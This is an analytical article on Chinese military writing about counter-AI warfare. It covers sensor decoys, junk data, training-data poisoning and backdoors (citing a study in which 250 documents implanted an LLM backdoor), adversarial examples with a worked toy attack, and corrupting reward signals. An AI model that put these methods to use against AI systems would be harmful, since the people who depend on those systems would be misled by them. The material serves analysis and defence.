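# Chinese military writing on deceiving, poisoning and jamming AI in war

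## Intelligentized warfare and the people who write about it

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, calls war in which artificial intelligence is used throughout sensing, command, weapons and logistics. Chinese officers and military scholars have debated it since about 2017. They write mostly about what AI could do for an army. They also write about how to make an enemy's AI fail, by feeding it false data, hiding from its sensors or cutting it off from its computers, and how to stop an enemy from doing the same to China's AI. They call these operations counter-AI warfare (反人工智能作战).

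The term "intelligentized warfare" has no agreed definition. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, collected 52 articles that Chinese official media published between October 2017 and December 2020, and found that most of the writers described intelligentized warfare without defining it. Li Shijiang and two co-authors at the PLA's National Defense University define it as a form of war that rests mainly on AI technologies and methods. Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a survey from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cites this definition alongside several competing ones. The writers' accounts of how war reached this point have much more in common.

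### Three stages of modernisation

Chinese military theory has Marxist roots, and its theorists hold that how people produce things in a given age determines how they fight. The official concept is the "form of warfare" (战争形态). *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) says that the PLA and the Party leadership define the concept's main attributes, and that planners build military strategy on it. Chinese accounts usually begin with swords and spears, followed by firearms. The PLA's modernisation concerns the three stages after that.

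- Mechanization (机械化) replaced human strength with engines. Its measures are range, mobility and destructive power, and its typical force is a column of tanks with aircraft overhead.
- Informatization (信息化) connects the machines. A naval officer's account in the Chinese press gives an example: on a long-distance patrol, a large destroyer shared data in real time with air force early-warning aircraft, naval observation stations and the army's long-range weapons.
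- Intelligentization (智能化) hands software some of the judgements that people used to make. An example is a swarm of drones that divides the targets among its members without an operator.

As late as 2015, the government's defence white paper described war as evolving towards informatization. On 18 October 2017 Xi Jinping, the Party's leader and chairman of its Central Military Commission, told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", the third stage. The white paper of July 2019 described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". On 30 July 2020 Xi called for the integrated development of all three stages. *中國大陸「機械化信息化智能化融合發展」之研究* (2022), by the Taiwanese officers 莊, 陳 and 徐, takes that date as the start of the present formula.

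The spokesman of the military delegation to China's legislature did not list intelligentization among the priorities of defence spending until March 2026, the *Global Times* journalist 郭 (2026) reported in *国防支出首提“智能化”*. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military expert whom 郭 interviewed, judged that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made important progress in informatization, but had only just begun intelligentization. The defence ministry had assessed the first two stages in almost the same words in 2020. Puranen and Kukkola explain that China's military strategic guidelines, the top-level directive for planning, define the current form of warfare as informatized. Official sources give no date for the full arrival of intelligentized warfare. The Party has therefore ordered the PLA to move towards intelligentized warfare, but does not yet officially describe it as the kind of war the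 PLA expects to fight in the near future.

Chinese writers disagree about how sharp a break the third stage makes. Li Minghai of the National Defense University treats it as a new mode of war, produced by a new mode of production in which AI does the calculating that brains once did. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call it the highest form of informatized warfare. 王 (2024), of the computing faculty at the National University of Defense Technology, allows for both views in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑*: the mechanized age produced the computer, which overcame that age's limits, and the information age produced AI, which will do the same. The dispute matters to anyone who plans to attack AI because, if intelligentized warfare grows out of informatized warfare, it inherits the same radio links, sensors and computing centres, and older methods of jamming and hacking keep much of their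 value against it.

### Kill chains, loops and systems

Chinese proposals for attacking AI rest on three ideas that are older than the AI itself.

The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. For example, a satellite detects a ship, analysts identify it, a commander decides to attack, a battery fires, and a drone checks whether the missile hit. Because each step depends on the one before, an opponent who cannot shoot down the missile can still defeat the strike by blinding the satellite, misleading the analysts or cutting communications between the commander and the battery.

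The OODA loop describes the same activity in terms of time. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The faster side changes the situation before the other has finished reacting, so the slower side keeps responding to events that are already past. AI appeals to PLA writers largely because of this advantage in speed. Sensors now produce more data than any staff can read, and software can sort it in time to be useful. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a November 2026 article on 中国军网 first printed in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng argue that putting AI inside the loop speeds up the decisions of the whole force. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found PLA writers expecting AI to speed up every step from collecting intelligence to deciding. Some writers in their sample also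 concluded that such speed would favour whoever strikes first.

The third idea is that victory comes from paralysing the enemy's "operation system" (作战体系), the system of systems that ties together the sensors, command posts and weapons of all its services. PLA theorists see war between modern forces as a contest between two such systems. As Puranen and Kukkola describe the theory, informatized operations aim for this paralysis, which does not require annihilating the enemy's forces. The attacker picks out critical nodes, such as command posts and radars, and disturbs the flow of information between them with missiles, computer code, radio interference or psychological pressure. A force may lose with most of its tanks and ships intact because its units can no longer find targets or receive orders.

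This theory gives every form of warfare its own kind of supremacy. In mechanized war, each side sought superior firepower and manoeuvre. In informatized war, it sought information supremacy, meaning a clearer and more current picture of the battlefield than the enemy had. For intelligentized war, Chinese authors write of supremacy in intelligence (制智权), which a side gains with better algorithms, more and better data, and by interfering with the thinking of the people on the other side. Attacks on an enemy's AI fit easily into this theory. AI is becoming the part of the operation system that turns observation into decision, and PLA theorists have long taught officers to look for the part the others depend on.

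By the same reasoning, the PLA's own systems are vulnerable. Sheng, Liang and Song warn that a highly connected force magnifies its weaknesses, because once one node fails, automated decisions can quickly spread the failure until the whole system collapses. They cite no case from combat or exercises, so the warning rests on reasoning about how networks behave. Still, they openly admit in the armed forces' own newspaper that the connections that make such a force fast can also spread errors through it.

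### Where an enemy can reach a model

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples. To build software that recognises warships in satellite pictures, engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures rather than writing down what a warship looks like. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its answers match the labels. Given a new picture, the finished model produces the most likely label. It relies entirely on statistical patterns that separated the training pictures from one another, some of which no person might trust. If most of the warships in the training set were in harbour, for example, the model may have learned to associate piers with the label "warship".

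An enemy can poison such a model's training data, for instance by adding pictures of destroyers labelled "merchant ship". A related attack plants a backdoor, a hidden flaw that has no effect until a chosen trigger, such as a particular painted mark, activates it. Once the model is in service, an enemy can fool it with decoys and camouflage, or more subtly with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads them. An enemy can also use cyberattacks, bombs and jamming against the model's processors, its electricity supply, and the links that bring data in and carry answers out. Jamming floods a link or a sensor with noise or false signals.

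Poisoning a model requires access to its data or software well before the fighting, perhaps years before. Deceiving a model already in service requires some knowledge of its sensors and of the features it has learned to detect. Attacking hardware or links requires only enough range and power, but the victim will usually notice the failure, whereas a poisoned or deceived model keeps producing output with no obvious sign of a fault.

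PLA writers usually divide the subject another way, into data, algorithms and computing power, which they regard as the foundations of military AI. In CNA's sample, 31 of the 52 articles discussed at least one of the three. One author compared algorithms to intelligence, computing power to speed and data to resources. The two divisions overlap only partly, because "attacking the algorithm" can mean planting a flaw during training or exploiting one in battle. Sheng, Liang and Song are closer to the engineer's view in listing three dangers to an AI-run force: poisoned data that contaminates the model, network attacks that paralyse the chain of command, and adversarial attacks that mislead its perception.

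Chinese authors also complain that AI is inflexible, solving problems within a fixed range but handling new situations badly. This differs from adversarial vulnerability, which allows an enemy to deliberately make a system fail. Unfamiliar weather, for example, may cause a model to err without any enemy action. An opponent can exploit this inflexibility by working out which situations a model wasn't trained on and then creating them.

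### Who writes, and with what authority

Chinese texts on these subjects range from Party leadership decisions to one lecturer's opinions, and a quotation loses most of its value if the reader cannot tell what kind of text it comes from.

The most authoritative sources are Party and state documents, including reports to Party congresses, guidance for five-year plans and the defence white papers issued by the State Council Information Office. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee called for faster integration of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization in its recommendations for the next five-year plan, so the goal is settled policy. Such documents commit China in broad terms to building an intelligentized force, but do not specify how a brigade should respond when the enemy jams its drones. Puranen and Kukkola note that China, unlike Russia, has published no strategic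 document devoted to military uses of AI.

Answers to questions of that kind belong in operational regulations, and the PLA keeps nearly all of its operational doctrine secret. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission announced that a trial outline for joint operations had come into force, but it did not publish the text. Outsiders cannot tell how much the secret doctrine says about AI. In 2021 Pollpeter and Kerrigan inferred from disagreements in the press that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of intelligentized warfare, and that it would need one before it could write doctrine. The inference was reasonable, but the PLA could have already made a decision that the press was not allowed to discuss.

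The glossary of military terms (军语) comes close to doctrine and is easier to learn about than doctrine itself. The PLA issues it to the whole force, and it sets the terms used in orders, plans and textbooks. A new edition reached the troops in November 2026, the first since 2011. *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* (康 and 贾, 2026) reports, citing the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, that more than 80 per cent of the content is new. The new edition comprises a general glossary, glossaries for each service and several specialist ones. New terms include "unmanned swarm saturation attack" (无人集群饱和攻击) and "bionic robot technology" (仿生机器人技术), and new categories cover the cyberspace force and the information support force.

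康 and 贾 mention no entry for counter-AI warfare, data poisoning or adversarial examples. They name only a handful of terms from a work in many parts, so the glossary may still include one. But there is no public sign of an official definition for any of these, though there is one for the swarm, a weapon that depends on autonomy. In late 2026, one of the compilers told the reporters that the new edition meets the basic needs of joint operations under future "informatized" conditions. This expert was still describing the coming war by the name of the second stage.

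Textbooks rank below these. The Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University have each published editions of the best known, the *Science of Military Strategy*. The academy's 2013 edition says that future wars will depend on information and that non-physical means such as cyberattack could paralyse an enemy's chain of command. A textbook of this standing does not bind commanders, but it shows what senior officers learn and which ideas their teachers consider sound.

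Most of the public argument about AI takes place on the theory pages of *PLA Daily*, which supplied 69 per cent of CNA's sample. The newspaper belongs to the armed forces and its editors answer to the Party, so an article there shows that an argument is permissible, and often that somebody wants officers to hear it, but not that anyone has to act on it. The clearest evidence is that most of the writers in the CNA sample expected people to remain in command of machines, while a minority expected machines to replace people altogether. A newspaper that was passing on orders could not have printed both views. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that such articles may not represent official policy, that they give technical problems little attention, and that they may not reflect what the PLA is building. The same caution applies to other foreign surveys of Chinese articles, such as the RAND Corporation's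 *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) and those by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

*在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (张, 2026), a column from 25 November 2026, is an example of the purely promotional kind. It compares preparing for intelligentized war to an examination question that nobody may skip and that goes to whoever answers first, and it contains no instructions to any unit. Its complaints are more informative than its slogans. 张 writes that some units have received new equipment but still plan and command by old habit, and that an advanced device without data connections or trained people becomes a scattered "technological ornament". The editors of an official newspaper published this criticism, which is decent evidence that the problem is real, but not of how common it is.

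An author's post matters as well as the place of publication. More than a quarter of the articles in the CNA sample had authors affiliated with the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's highest research institute for military science, whose experts also help compile the glossary. Lecturers at branch colleges and engineers at state electronics companies publish on these subjects too. The academy authors' opinions are probably closer to future doctrine, though they don't become doctrine until the Central Military Commission adopts them.

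Journals of the military academies, such as the one in which 王 set out the links between the three stages, allow longer and more careful argument than a newspaper column. Papers by defence engineers are a different kind of evidence. *多模态大模型在军事智能中的研究与启示* (Lei, Wu and Wang, 2026), for example, examines how models that handle several kinds of data, such as pictures and text, might serve in future combat. The first author's listed address is a numbered PLA unit in Urumqi. A paper like this shows that people inside the PLA are studying a technique and roughly how well they understand it. Procurement notices and exercise reports are needed to establish whether any unit has the technique in service.

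## Deceiving sensors and poisoning data

On 20 May 2025 *PLA Daily* printed "Focusing on counter-AI operations in intelligentized warfare" (*关注智能化战争中的反人工智能作战*), by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University. In May 2020 the newspaper had already warned that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when the data are toxic, listing this among the dangers of using AI in war. Kang and Li's article lists targets for exploiting that weakness.

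This section draws their argument from two secondary accounts in English, so the wording is foreign analysts' translation and paraphrase. The shorter account is by Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. According to their summary, the article predicts that adversaries such as the United States will rely heavily on AI in future conflicts. It concludes that the PLA must adopt AI itself and also learn to anticipate an enemy's algorithms and decision cycles and disrupt them by asymmetric means, meaning methods that avoid competing where the enemy is strong. For example, spoiling an opponent's model may take far fewer resources than building a better one.

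Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the American think tank New America, and Tye Graham give the fuller account in *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Defense One, 2025). They do not say who wrote the article they describe, but its month, series and subject match those of Kang and Li's. They report three groups of targets.

- Operations against data put junk data and corrupted examples into what the enemy collects, and change how vehicles appear to radar, heat sensors and cameras. Coatings and emitters give one vehicle the profile of another, down to the vibration of its engine.
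- Operations against algorithms exploit a model's weak spots with logic tricks and specially made inputs, so that it draws wrong conclusions or wastes time on fruitless searches.
- Operations against computing power destroy data centres and links with missiles or cyberattacks (hard kill), or flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise that ties up the computers still running (soft kill).

The article reportedly argues that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" is to hit all three at once. This makes sense because if an attack is of only one kind, the victim can recover. Engineers who still have computers and clean records can retrain a poisoned model, and a staff that has lost one data centre can move its work to another. But poisoning has to begin long before the fighting, so "at once" can only mean that the effects should arrive together. To achieve that, a planner has to know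 when war comes whether the peacetime poisoning worked, which is very hard to find out.

### Plan of attack or warning

Foreign analysts interpret Kang and Li's article differently. Singer and Graham read it as a plan of attack, in which the PLA treats the adversary's AI as a set of targets and assigns work to hit each part. Wang and colleagues cite "Kang and Li (2025)" in their RAND survey, in a chapter on the vulnerabilities that Chinese authors see in AI. They describe the two professors as worried that adversaries might attack the computing centres and power plants on which AI depends. Both readings concern the same text, because the survey's reference list has only one work by Kang and Li from 2025, the *PLA Daily* article of 20 May.

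The evidence favours the offensive reading. Morris and colleagues also describe the article as a call for ways to counter an enemy's AI. Its title uses the word "operations" (作战), the ordinary Chinese military word for fighting. Advice on disguising a vehicle from AI-assisted surveillance is useful only against an enemy that has such surveillance. RAND's single sentence mentions one detail, computing centres and power plants, which the article would include on either reading because they are the obvious targets for a hard kill. Still, the two engineers who wrote the article almost certainly realised that any list of ways to break an AI system also shows what their own side's systems must withstand.

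Chinese officers also had reason to expect such attacks. Two months earlier, an American opinion article, C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), had called for a doctrine of AI countermeasures against China. It recommended polluting large language models and attacking their hardware with radio-frequency weapons. It also recommended exploiting enemy leaders' biases and searching for flaws using Conway's law, the observation that a system's design tends to copy the structure of the organisation that built it. Anyone who breaks an AI system down into its parts will arrive at much the same targets, so the similarity to the Chinese scheme need not mean that either side borrowed from the other.

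The threefold scheme comes from an article by two academics in a newspaper series, so Singer and Graham have weaker support for writing that the PLA "conceives its counter-AI playbook" this way. Morris and colleagues place the article among seven pieces on data that *PLA Daily* ran that May. The editors evidently wanted readers to pay attention to the subject, but publishing the articles did not amount to adopting the scheme as doctrine.

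### False signatures and decoys

Armies were deceiving enemy sensors long before AI, and this part of the scheme needs the least knowledge of how AI works. A recognition model identifies a gun from sensor measurements, such as its shape and shadow in a photograph, the heat of its engine or barrel, and the strength and pattern of its radar echo. These make up the gun's signature. A deceiver can make a real gun resemble a lorry or a hillside, or give a worthless object the signature of a gun.

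The deceiver first has to find out which sensors the enemy uses. Green paint does nothing against a heat sensor, and a plywood gun that looks perfect from the air may return almost no radar echo. The deceiver then has to build covers and decoys that work against those sensors, preferably all of them at once, since a modern force compares readings from different sensors. Crews must also place the decoys where guns would plausibly stand and make them behave like guns. Products on sale in China reflect these demands. According to Singer and Graham, Huaqin Technology markets camouflage that hides radar, infrared and visual signatures together, and JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. A radar whose antenna never turns will look suspicious under continuous drone surveillance.

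None of this requires access to the enemy's computers, because the enemy's own satellites and drones collect the false information and send it back. Crews can set out decoys within hours, although the design may depend on years of intelligence about what the enemy's sensors measure. An army can also keep improving its decoys during a war by observing which ones the enemy shoots at.

How well decoys work depends heavily on the enemy's classifier, the program that decides which objects are guns. Suppose, using invented figures, that an artillery force sets out 60 decoys among its 20 real guns. If the classifier flags 90 per cent of the real guns and 50 per cent of the decoys, it flags 18 guns and 30 decoys, so 37.5 per cent of the 48 targets are real. If engineers improve the classifier so that it flags only 10 per cent of the decoys, it flags 18 guns and 6 decoys, so 75 per cent of the 24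 targets are real.

The general rule is short. With G guns and D decoys, and a classifier that flags a share r of the guns and a share f of the decoys:

share of flagged targets that are real = rG / (rG + fD)

The table adds two cases. In the first, the defender responds to the better classifier with more decoys. In the second, the defender faces the original classifier but also disguises the guns, so the classifier flags only 30 per cent of them.

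| Case | Guns flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of targets that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, 60 decoys | 18 of 20 | 30 of 60 | 37.5% |
| Better classifier, 60 decoys | 18 of 20 | 6 of 60 | 75% |
| Better classifier, 300 decoys | 18 of 20 | 30 of 300 | 37.5% |
| Original classifier, 60 decoys, guns disguised | 6 of 20 | 30 of 60 | 16.7% |

If an attacker fired 24 missiles, each at a different flagged target chosen at random, and every missile destroyed its target, the attacker would destroy 9 guns on average in the first case and 18 in the second. To cancel the improvement by numbers alone, the defender would need five times as many decoys. But an attacker with 48 missiles would destroy 18 guns in either case. Decoys use up the enemy's missiles and time, so they protect best against an enemy who is short of both, and less well against one with cheap attack drones. Disguise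 instead keeps the gun off the target list.

The figure of 50 per cent can also mislead because a model tends to return the same answer for the same kind of object, whereas human observers would differ over a given decoy. Sixty identical decoys may therefore nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. If they all succeed, only 18 of the 78 flagged targets, or 23 per cent, are real guns, and if they all fail, all 18 flagged targets are real. A careful deceiver would mix several designs so that one failure does not expose every decoy. The attacker, if careful, would strike a few targets first, inspect the wreckage, and correct the classifier before attacking the rest.

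That inspection is one of several ways decoys fail. A satellite may have recorded a crew unloading and inflating them. A second sensor may detect no engine heat from a "tank" that has the right outline. A battery that never fires, moves or receives ammunition looks suspicious after a few days. Each decoy the enemy identifies also becomes a labelled training picture, so the same design will probably work less well next time. Singer and Graham cite a 2024 Chinese study of how an unmanned underwater vehicle attacking a ship could detect and ignore acoustic decoys.

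Some decoys absorb enemy fire and also reveal where it came from. In an exercise at Zhurihe, on the edge of the Gobi Desert, the defending side used such decoys to find the attackers' guns.

### Junk data in the collection stream

Decoys target the sensor itself, while junk data enter later, among the signals, messages, pictures and reports that a staff gathers and software then sorts. Unlike jamming, sending junk data leaves the enemy's links working, because the data can do harm only if the enemy receives them.

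Junk data can harm an AI system in two ways, which call for different preparation. Large volumes of false radio calls, empty messages and duplicate reports use up processing time and bury the few items that matter. A smaller amount of false content can lead the software to a particular wrong conclusion, such as where on the coast a brigade is assembling. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Zeng and Li, which warns that enemies could use fake signals, maps and videos to deceive the PLA's own AI and create a new kind of fog of war.

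PLA writers expect AI to cope with at least the first kind. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, a *PLA Daily* article of 24 November 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng write that commanders used to piece together a picture from too little information but will in future have far too much, so the main task of perception will become "noise reduction" (降噪). Algorithms will rate each item for reliability and timeliness, look for linked features, abnormal deviations and meaning, and discard the rest. The commander will receive a short, prioritized list instead of the raw data. Such a filter would remove crude junk, which is repetitive, has no connection to other sensor reports and often contradicts them.

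Enough junk can still defeat a good filter, by the same arithmetic as with decoys. Suppose that a staff receives 100 true reports of enemy activity and 9,900 junk ones, and that its filter passes 95 per cent of the true reports and 5 per cent of the junk. The commander's list holds 95 true items and 495 false ones, so about 16 per cent of it is true. If the enemy produces ten times as much junk, the same filter passes 4,950 false items, and less than 2 per cent of the list is true. Engineers would have to cut the filter's error rate on junk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent to restore the earlier proportion. A decoy gun costs money and needs a truck to move it, but a program can generate another hundred thousand messages for almost nothing. This tends to favour the sender unless the staff can close the channel or require proof of where a message comes from.

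Junk data with false content has to agree with other evidence, because a filter that looks for linked features will accept a lie more readily if two apparently separate sources report it. Zhang and Meng write that software can extract the personal habits with which an opposing commander gives orders from a great mass of communications. If the opponent knows this, a signals unit can imitate those habits in false traffic and make a headquarters seem to be where it is not. Zhang and Meng do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the technique, and armies used false radio traffic to mislead human listeners long before such software existed.

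These attacks need more access than decoys but less than poisoning. An attacker can send false signals with a transmitter within range of the enemy's receivers, and needs only an internet connection to post false messages and videos where the enemy gathers public information. To put a false report into a closed military network, the attacker must break into it or capture a device that belongs to it. The volume attack can begin on the day of battle, and probably should, since a staff that has weeks to study the junk will learn to filter it. False content takes longer, because a unit that is first heard on the radio on the eve of an offensive looks fake. The sender may have to transmit as that unit for weeks or months beforehand.

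Junk also reaches people the sender did not mean to target. The sender's own receivers pick up false radio signals, and friendly units will waste time on them unless they know which signals are false. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that using AI to analyze large amounts of data makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. A false ship position or map that misleads an intelligence service can also mislead a port or a rescue service.

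### Poisoned training data

Decoys and junk data act on a model while it is in use, and their effect ends when the enemy removes them or stops being fooled by them. When a model is trained on poisoned examples, every copy used in the field carries what it learned from them. Singer and Graham report that a 2024 study by PLA researchers lists polluting data and inserting backdoors among the methods of soft kill, so Chinese military researchers as well as newspapers have written about poisoning.

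A data-poisoning attack does harm only if it succeeds at every stage. The attacker must place false examples in a source the enemy uses, the enemy's engineers must select that source, and the examples must survive cleaning and labelling. The model must then learn the false pattern strongly enough to retain it through later training on clean data, and the testers must miss it. Finally, the enemy must field that version of the model, and the situation that triggers the error must arise in battle.

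An insider or a compromised contractor can alter training examples and labels directly. Someone who sells data or software to the enemy's suppliers has nearly as good a chance of doing so. Anyone can publish text and pictures on the open internet, but most military recognition models probably learn from secret pictures that outsiders can't access.

A country can poison an enemy's training data without breaking into its systems. Militaries learn what foreign equipment looks like mainly by watching it in peacetime, so the side being watched has some influence over what the enemy's model learns. Parading disguised warships for years may backfire, because if analysts identify the ships and label them correctly, the model learns to recognise the disguise. A subtler method is to give the model a misleading feature to rely on. If a navy's destroyers always exercise with a conspicuous white panel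 on deck, the model may come to rely on the panel even though every label is correct. It may then miss the destroyers when their crews remove the panels in wartime. This method fails if the training pictures come from enough sources, or if engineers cover up parts of each picture to see what the model depends on.

An attacker gains more by poisoning a database that many commanders share. Zhang and Meng look forward to databases of past wars, exercises and other military operations, from which any commander's software can draw lessons. They present this as a way to share one officer's experience with others. False records would be shared too, and officers who consult the system separately may mistake its identical answers for independent confirmation.

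The best-known recent measurement of how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a large model comes from civilian research. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and gave the larger models proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each began with ordinary writing, followed by a short trigger phrase and random gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce nonsense whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

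A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably implant the backdoor, but 250 implanted it in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the data, which would make larger training sets harder to poison. In this experiment, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share. The team found the same pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task.

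How far this finding applies to war is uncertain. The experimenters chose the training data themselves, so they never had to get false documents past an enemy's engineers. Their backdoor was also simple and made the model produce gibberish, which a user would notice at once. A backdoor that made a model fail to detect one class of ship would be far more useful to an enemy, and might need more examples or fewer. Military image collections are also often small. In a set of 5,000 pictures, 250 false ones would be one in twenty, and a person checking labels would probably come across some of them. The finding applies more directly to the large language models that staffs are beginning to use for reading reports and drafting plans, since these are trained on more public text than anyone could read.

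The greatest difficulty with poisoning data is the lack of feedback. A battery commander can see within minutes whether the enemy is shelling the decoys, but someone who planted false examples three years ago usually can't tell whether the enemy used them, whether the model trained on them is still in service, or whether later versions are still affected. Testing the backdoor before the war might reveal it to the enemy. A commander could treat poisoning as a possible bonus, but would be rash to send aircraft along a route that is safe only if the enemy's model fails. This is a serious obstacle to the simultaneous attack on data, algorithms and computing power that Kang and Li reportedly recommend. Of the methods they place under data, only false signatures and decoys can be ordered, observed and corrected during the battle.

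## Misleading algorithms, jamming links and overloading computers

An attacker who can't reach an enemy's training data can still attack the finished model, the computers it runs on and the links between them. These targets make up the other two parts of the scheme in *PLA Daily*, algorithms and computing power. Under algorithms, Singer and Graham list specially made inputs and interference with the "reward" signals from which some systems learn. They also cite other PLA commentators who advise testing how an enemy's algorithms make decisions and manoeuvring in ways that upset the patterns those algorithms favour. Singer and Graham don't explain how any of this would work, but computer scientists, many of them Chinese, have published a great deal about most of these techniques.

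### Inputs made to mislead a model

Researchers usually define an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model misread it, as the solution to a maximisation problem. Take an image x with the correct label y, a model f, and a loss function L, which gives a higher number the further the model's answer is from the correct one. The attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss as far as possible without exceeding a size limit ε:

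maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Without the limit, the attacker could swap the picture for another one. Researchers measure the size of the change in several ways, such as the number of pixels changed or the largest change to any single pixel. The formula covers attacks in which any wrong answer will do. Producing a particular wrong answer, such as "fishing boat", is usually harder.

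A toy model shows how small changes add up. It multiplies each of 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness of 1,000 points in a picture, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If the total is above zero, it classifies the picture as showing a tank. An attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the total by 0.001, so all 1,000 lower it by 1.0. A picture of a tank that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model no longer detects the tank.

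Random noise of the same size does much less harm because most of the shifts cancel out. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift, the score typically moves by only about 0.03. A model can therefore work well in dust and rain but fail against an alteration designed to mislead it. Neural networks are far more complicated than this sum, but many respond to small changes in roughly the same way.

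Chinese scientists follow this research closely. Zhang Jiawei, Wu Hao, Yuan Lin and colleagues (2026) survey it in *对抗样本生成、防御与应用研究综述*, published in the *Journal of Image and Graphics*. Zhang and Yuan work at Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Wu and co-author Luo Xiangyang work at the State Key Laboratory of Mathematical Engineering and Advanced Computing in Zhengzhou, a military laboratory of the PLA Information Engineering University. The other four authors come from Huaiyin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, Qilu University of Technology and Nankai University. The paper's examples are civilian, such as a photograph of a raccoon that a network labels a camel after almost invisible changes. The survey attributes this weakness to the boundary a network learns between two classes, which is close to the true boundary but doesn't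 match it exactly. A small change can move a picture into the area between the two, where the network mislabels it.

Other PLA researchers have applied the idea to military systems. In *军事智能数据安全问题* (2024), Lu Zhengzhi, Huang Xichen and Peng Bo of the National University of Defense Technology examine adversarial attacks on military data, including attacks that alter physical objects. They write as defenders and propose measures to reduce the risk to military AI.

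### From the laboratory to the field

The attacker in the toy model knew the sign of every weight. This is a white-box attack, in which the attacker can see the model's structure and internal numbers and calculate which changes will do the most harm. In war, an attacker normally won't have this knowledge of an enemy's model and will have to use a black-box attack.

An attacker can get round the problem by building a substitute model, designing the alteration against that, and hoping that the alteration also fools the real model. Zhang and colleagues describe this method as needing few resources but unstable, because the two models may differ too much. In the toy model, a poor substitute quickly weakens the attack. If the attacker gets the direction right for 75 per cent of the inputs, the wrong shifts cancel a third of the right ones, and the score falls by 0.5 instead of 1.0. At 60 per cent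 it falls by 0.2, so the tank that scored 0.6 stays on the screen in both cases.

An attacker in the laboratory can also edit every pixel of the picture, whereas a tank crew can repaint only the tank. If the tank fills 100 of the 1,000 points, shifts of 0.1 lower the score by only 0.1. The crew would have to shift each point ten times as far for the full effect, which may be more than paint can achieve and would be easier to notice. The pattern must also keep working as the drone's height and angle change, in sun and in shade, and after the drone's software compresses the picture for transmission. Several teams in the survey found that ordinary JPEG compression often stops an adversarial example from working.

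Physical attacks are still possible. The survey describes a stop sign with a printed pattern that a car's recognition network misread as a speed limit sign from several angles and distances, and a 3D-printed turtle that a network misclassified as a rifle from many angles. But the experimenters had access to the models they were attacking and could keep adjusting their designs until they worked.

A captured drone could give an army some of the same access. A drone that recognises targets on board has to carry a copy of its model, which the captor may be able to extract. In *矛与盾的角力与争锋*, a *PLA Daily* article about drones and defences against them, Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong (2021) mention public reports that Iran used electronic deception to capture an American RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone in December 2011. A captor who recovers a current model can use it to design and test disguises,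 at least until the enemy replaces it.

### Rewards, probes and unfamiliar manoeuvres

Some systems learn by trial and error rather than from labelled examples. They try an action, receive a number called a reward that rates the result, and adjust their behaviour to get higher rewards. If an enemy can influence the reward, the system will learn the wrong behaviour.

A radar jammer could learn which of two techniques to use by counting a success whenever the enemy radar changes its behaviour as radars do when they lose a target. Suppose technique A actually works 60 per cent of the time and technique B only 20 per cent. If the radar crew pretends to have lost the target in three quarters of the cases where B fails, B appears to work 80 per cent of the time, and the jammer starts choosing it over A. This corrupts the jammer's learning without touching its software, but the crew has to recognise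 which technique the jammer is using and accept some disruption to its own work.

False rewards work only on a system that is still learning, whether during operations or between them. Most recognition models are trained before they enter service, and false rewards cannot change them afterwards. But a fully trained system can still be misled if its goal was badly chosen. For example, a reconnaissance program that scores points for every new radio source will keep visiting cheap transmitters as long as the enemy keeps switching them on. Singer and Graham mention broken reward signals and fruitless searches in the same clause, so it is hard to tell which mechanism the Chinese writers had in mind.

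China would be vulnerable to attacks on rewards if it built the systems some of its researchers want. According to the South China Morning Post's *‘New form of war’* (2026), one Chinese team envisions a "self-evolving" electronic warfare network that learns continuously from its surroundings and changes its communication strategies without waiting for people. An enemy supplies part of those surroundings, so it would have some influence over what the network learns.

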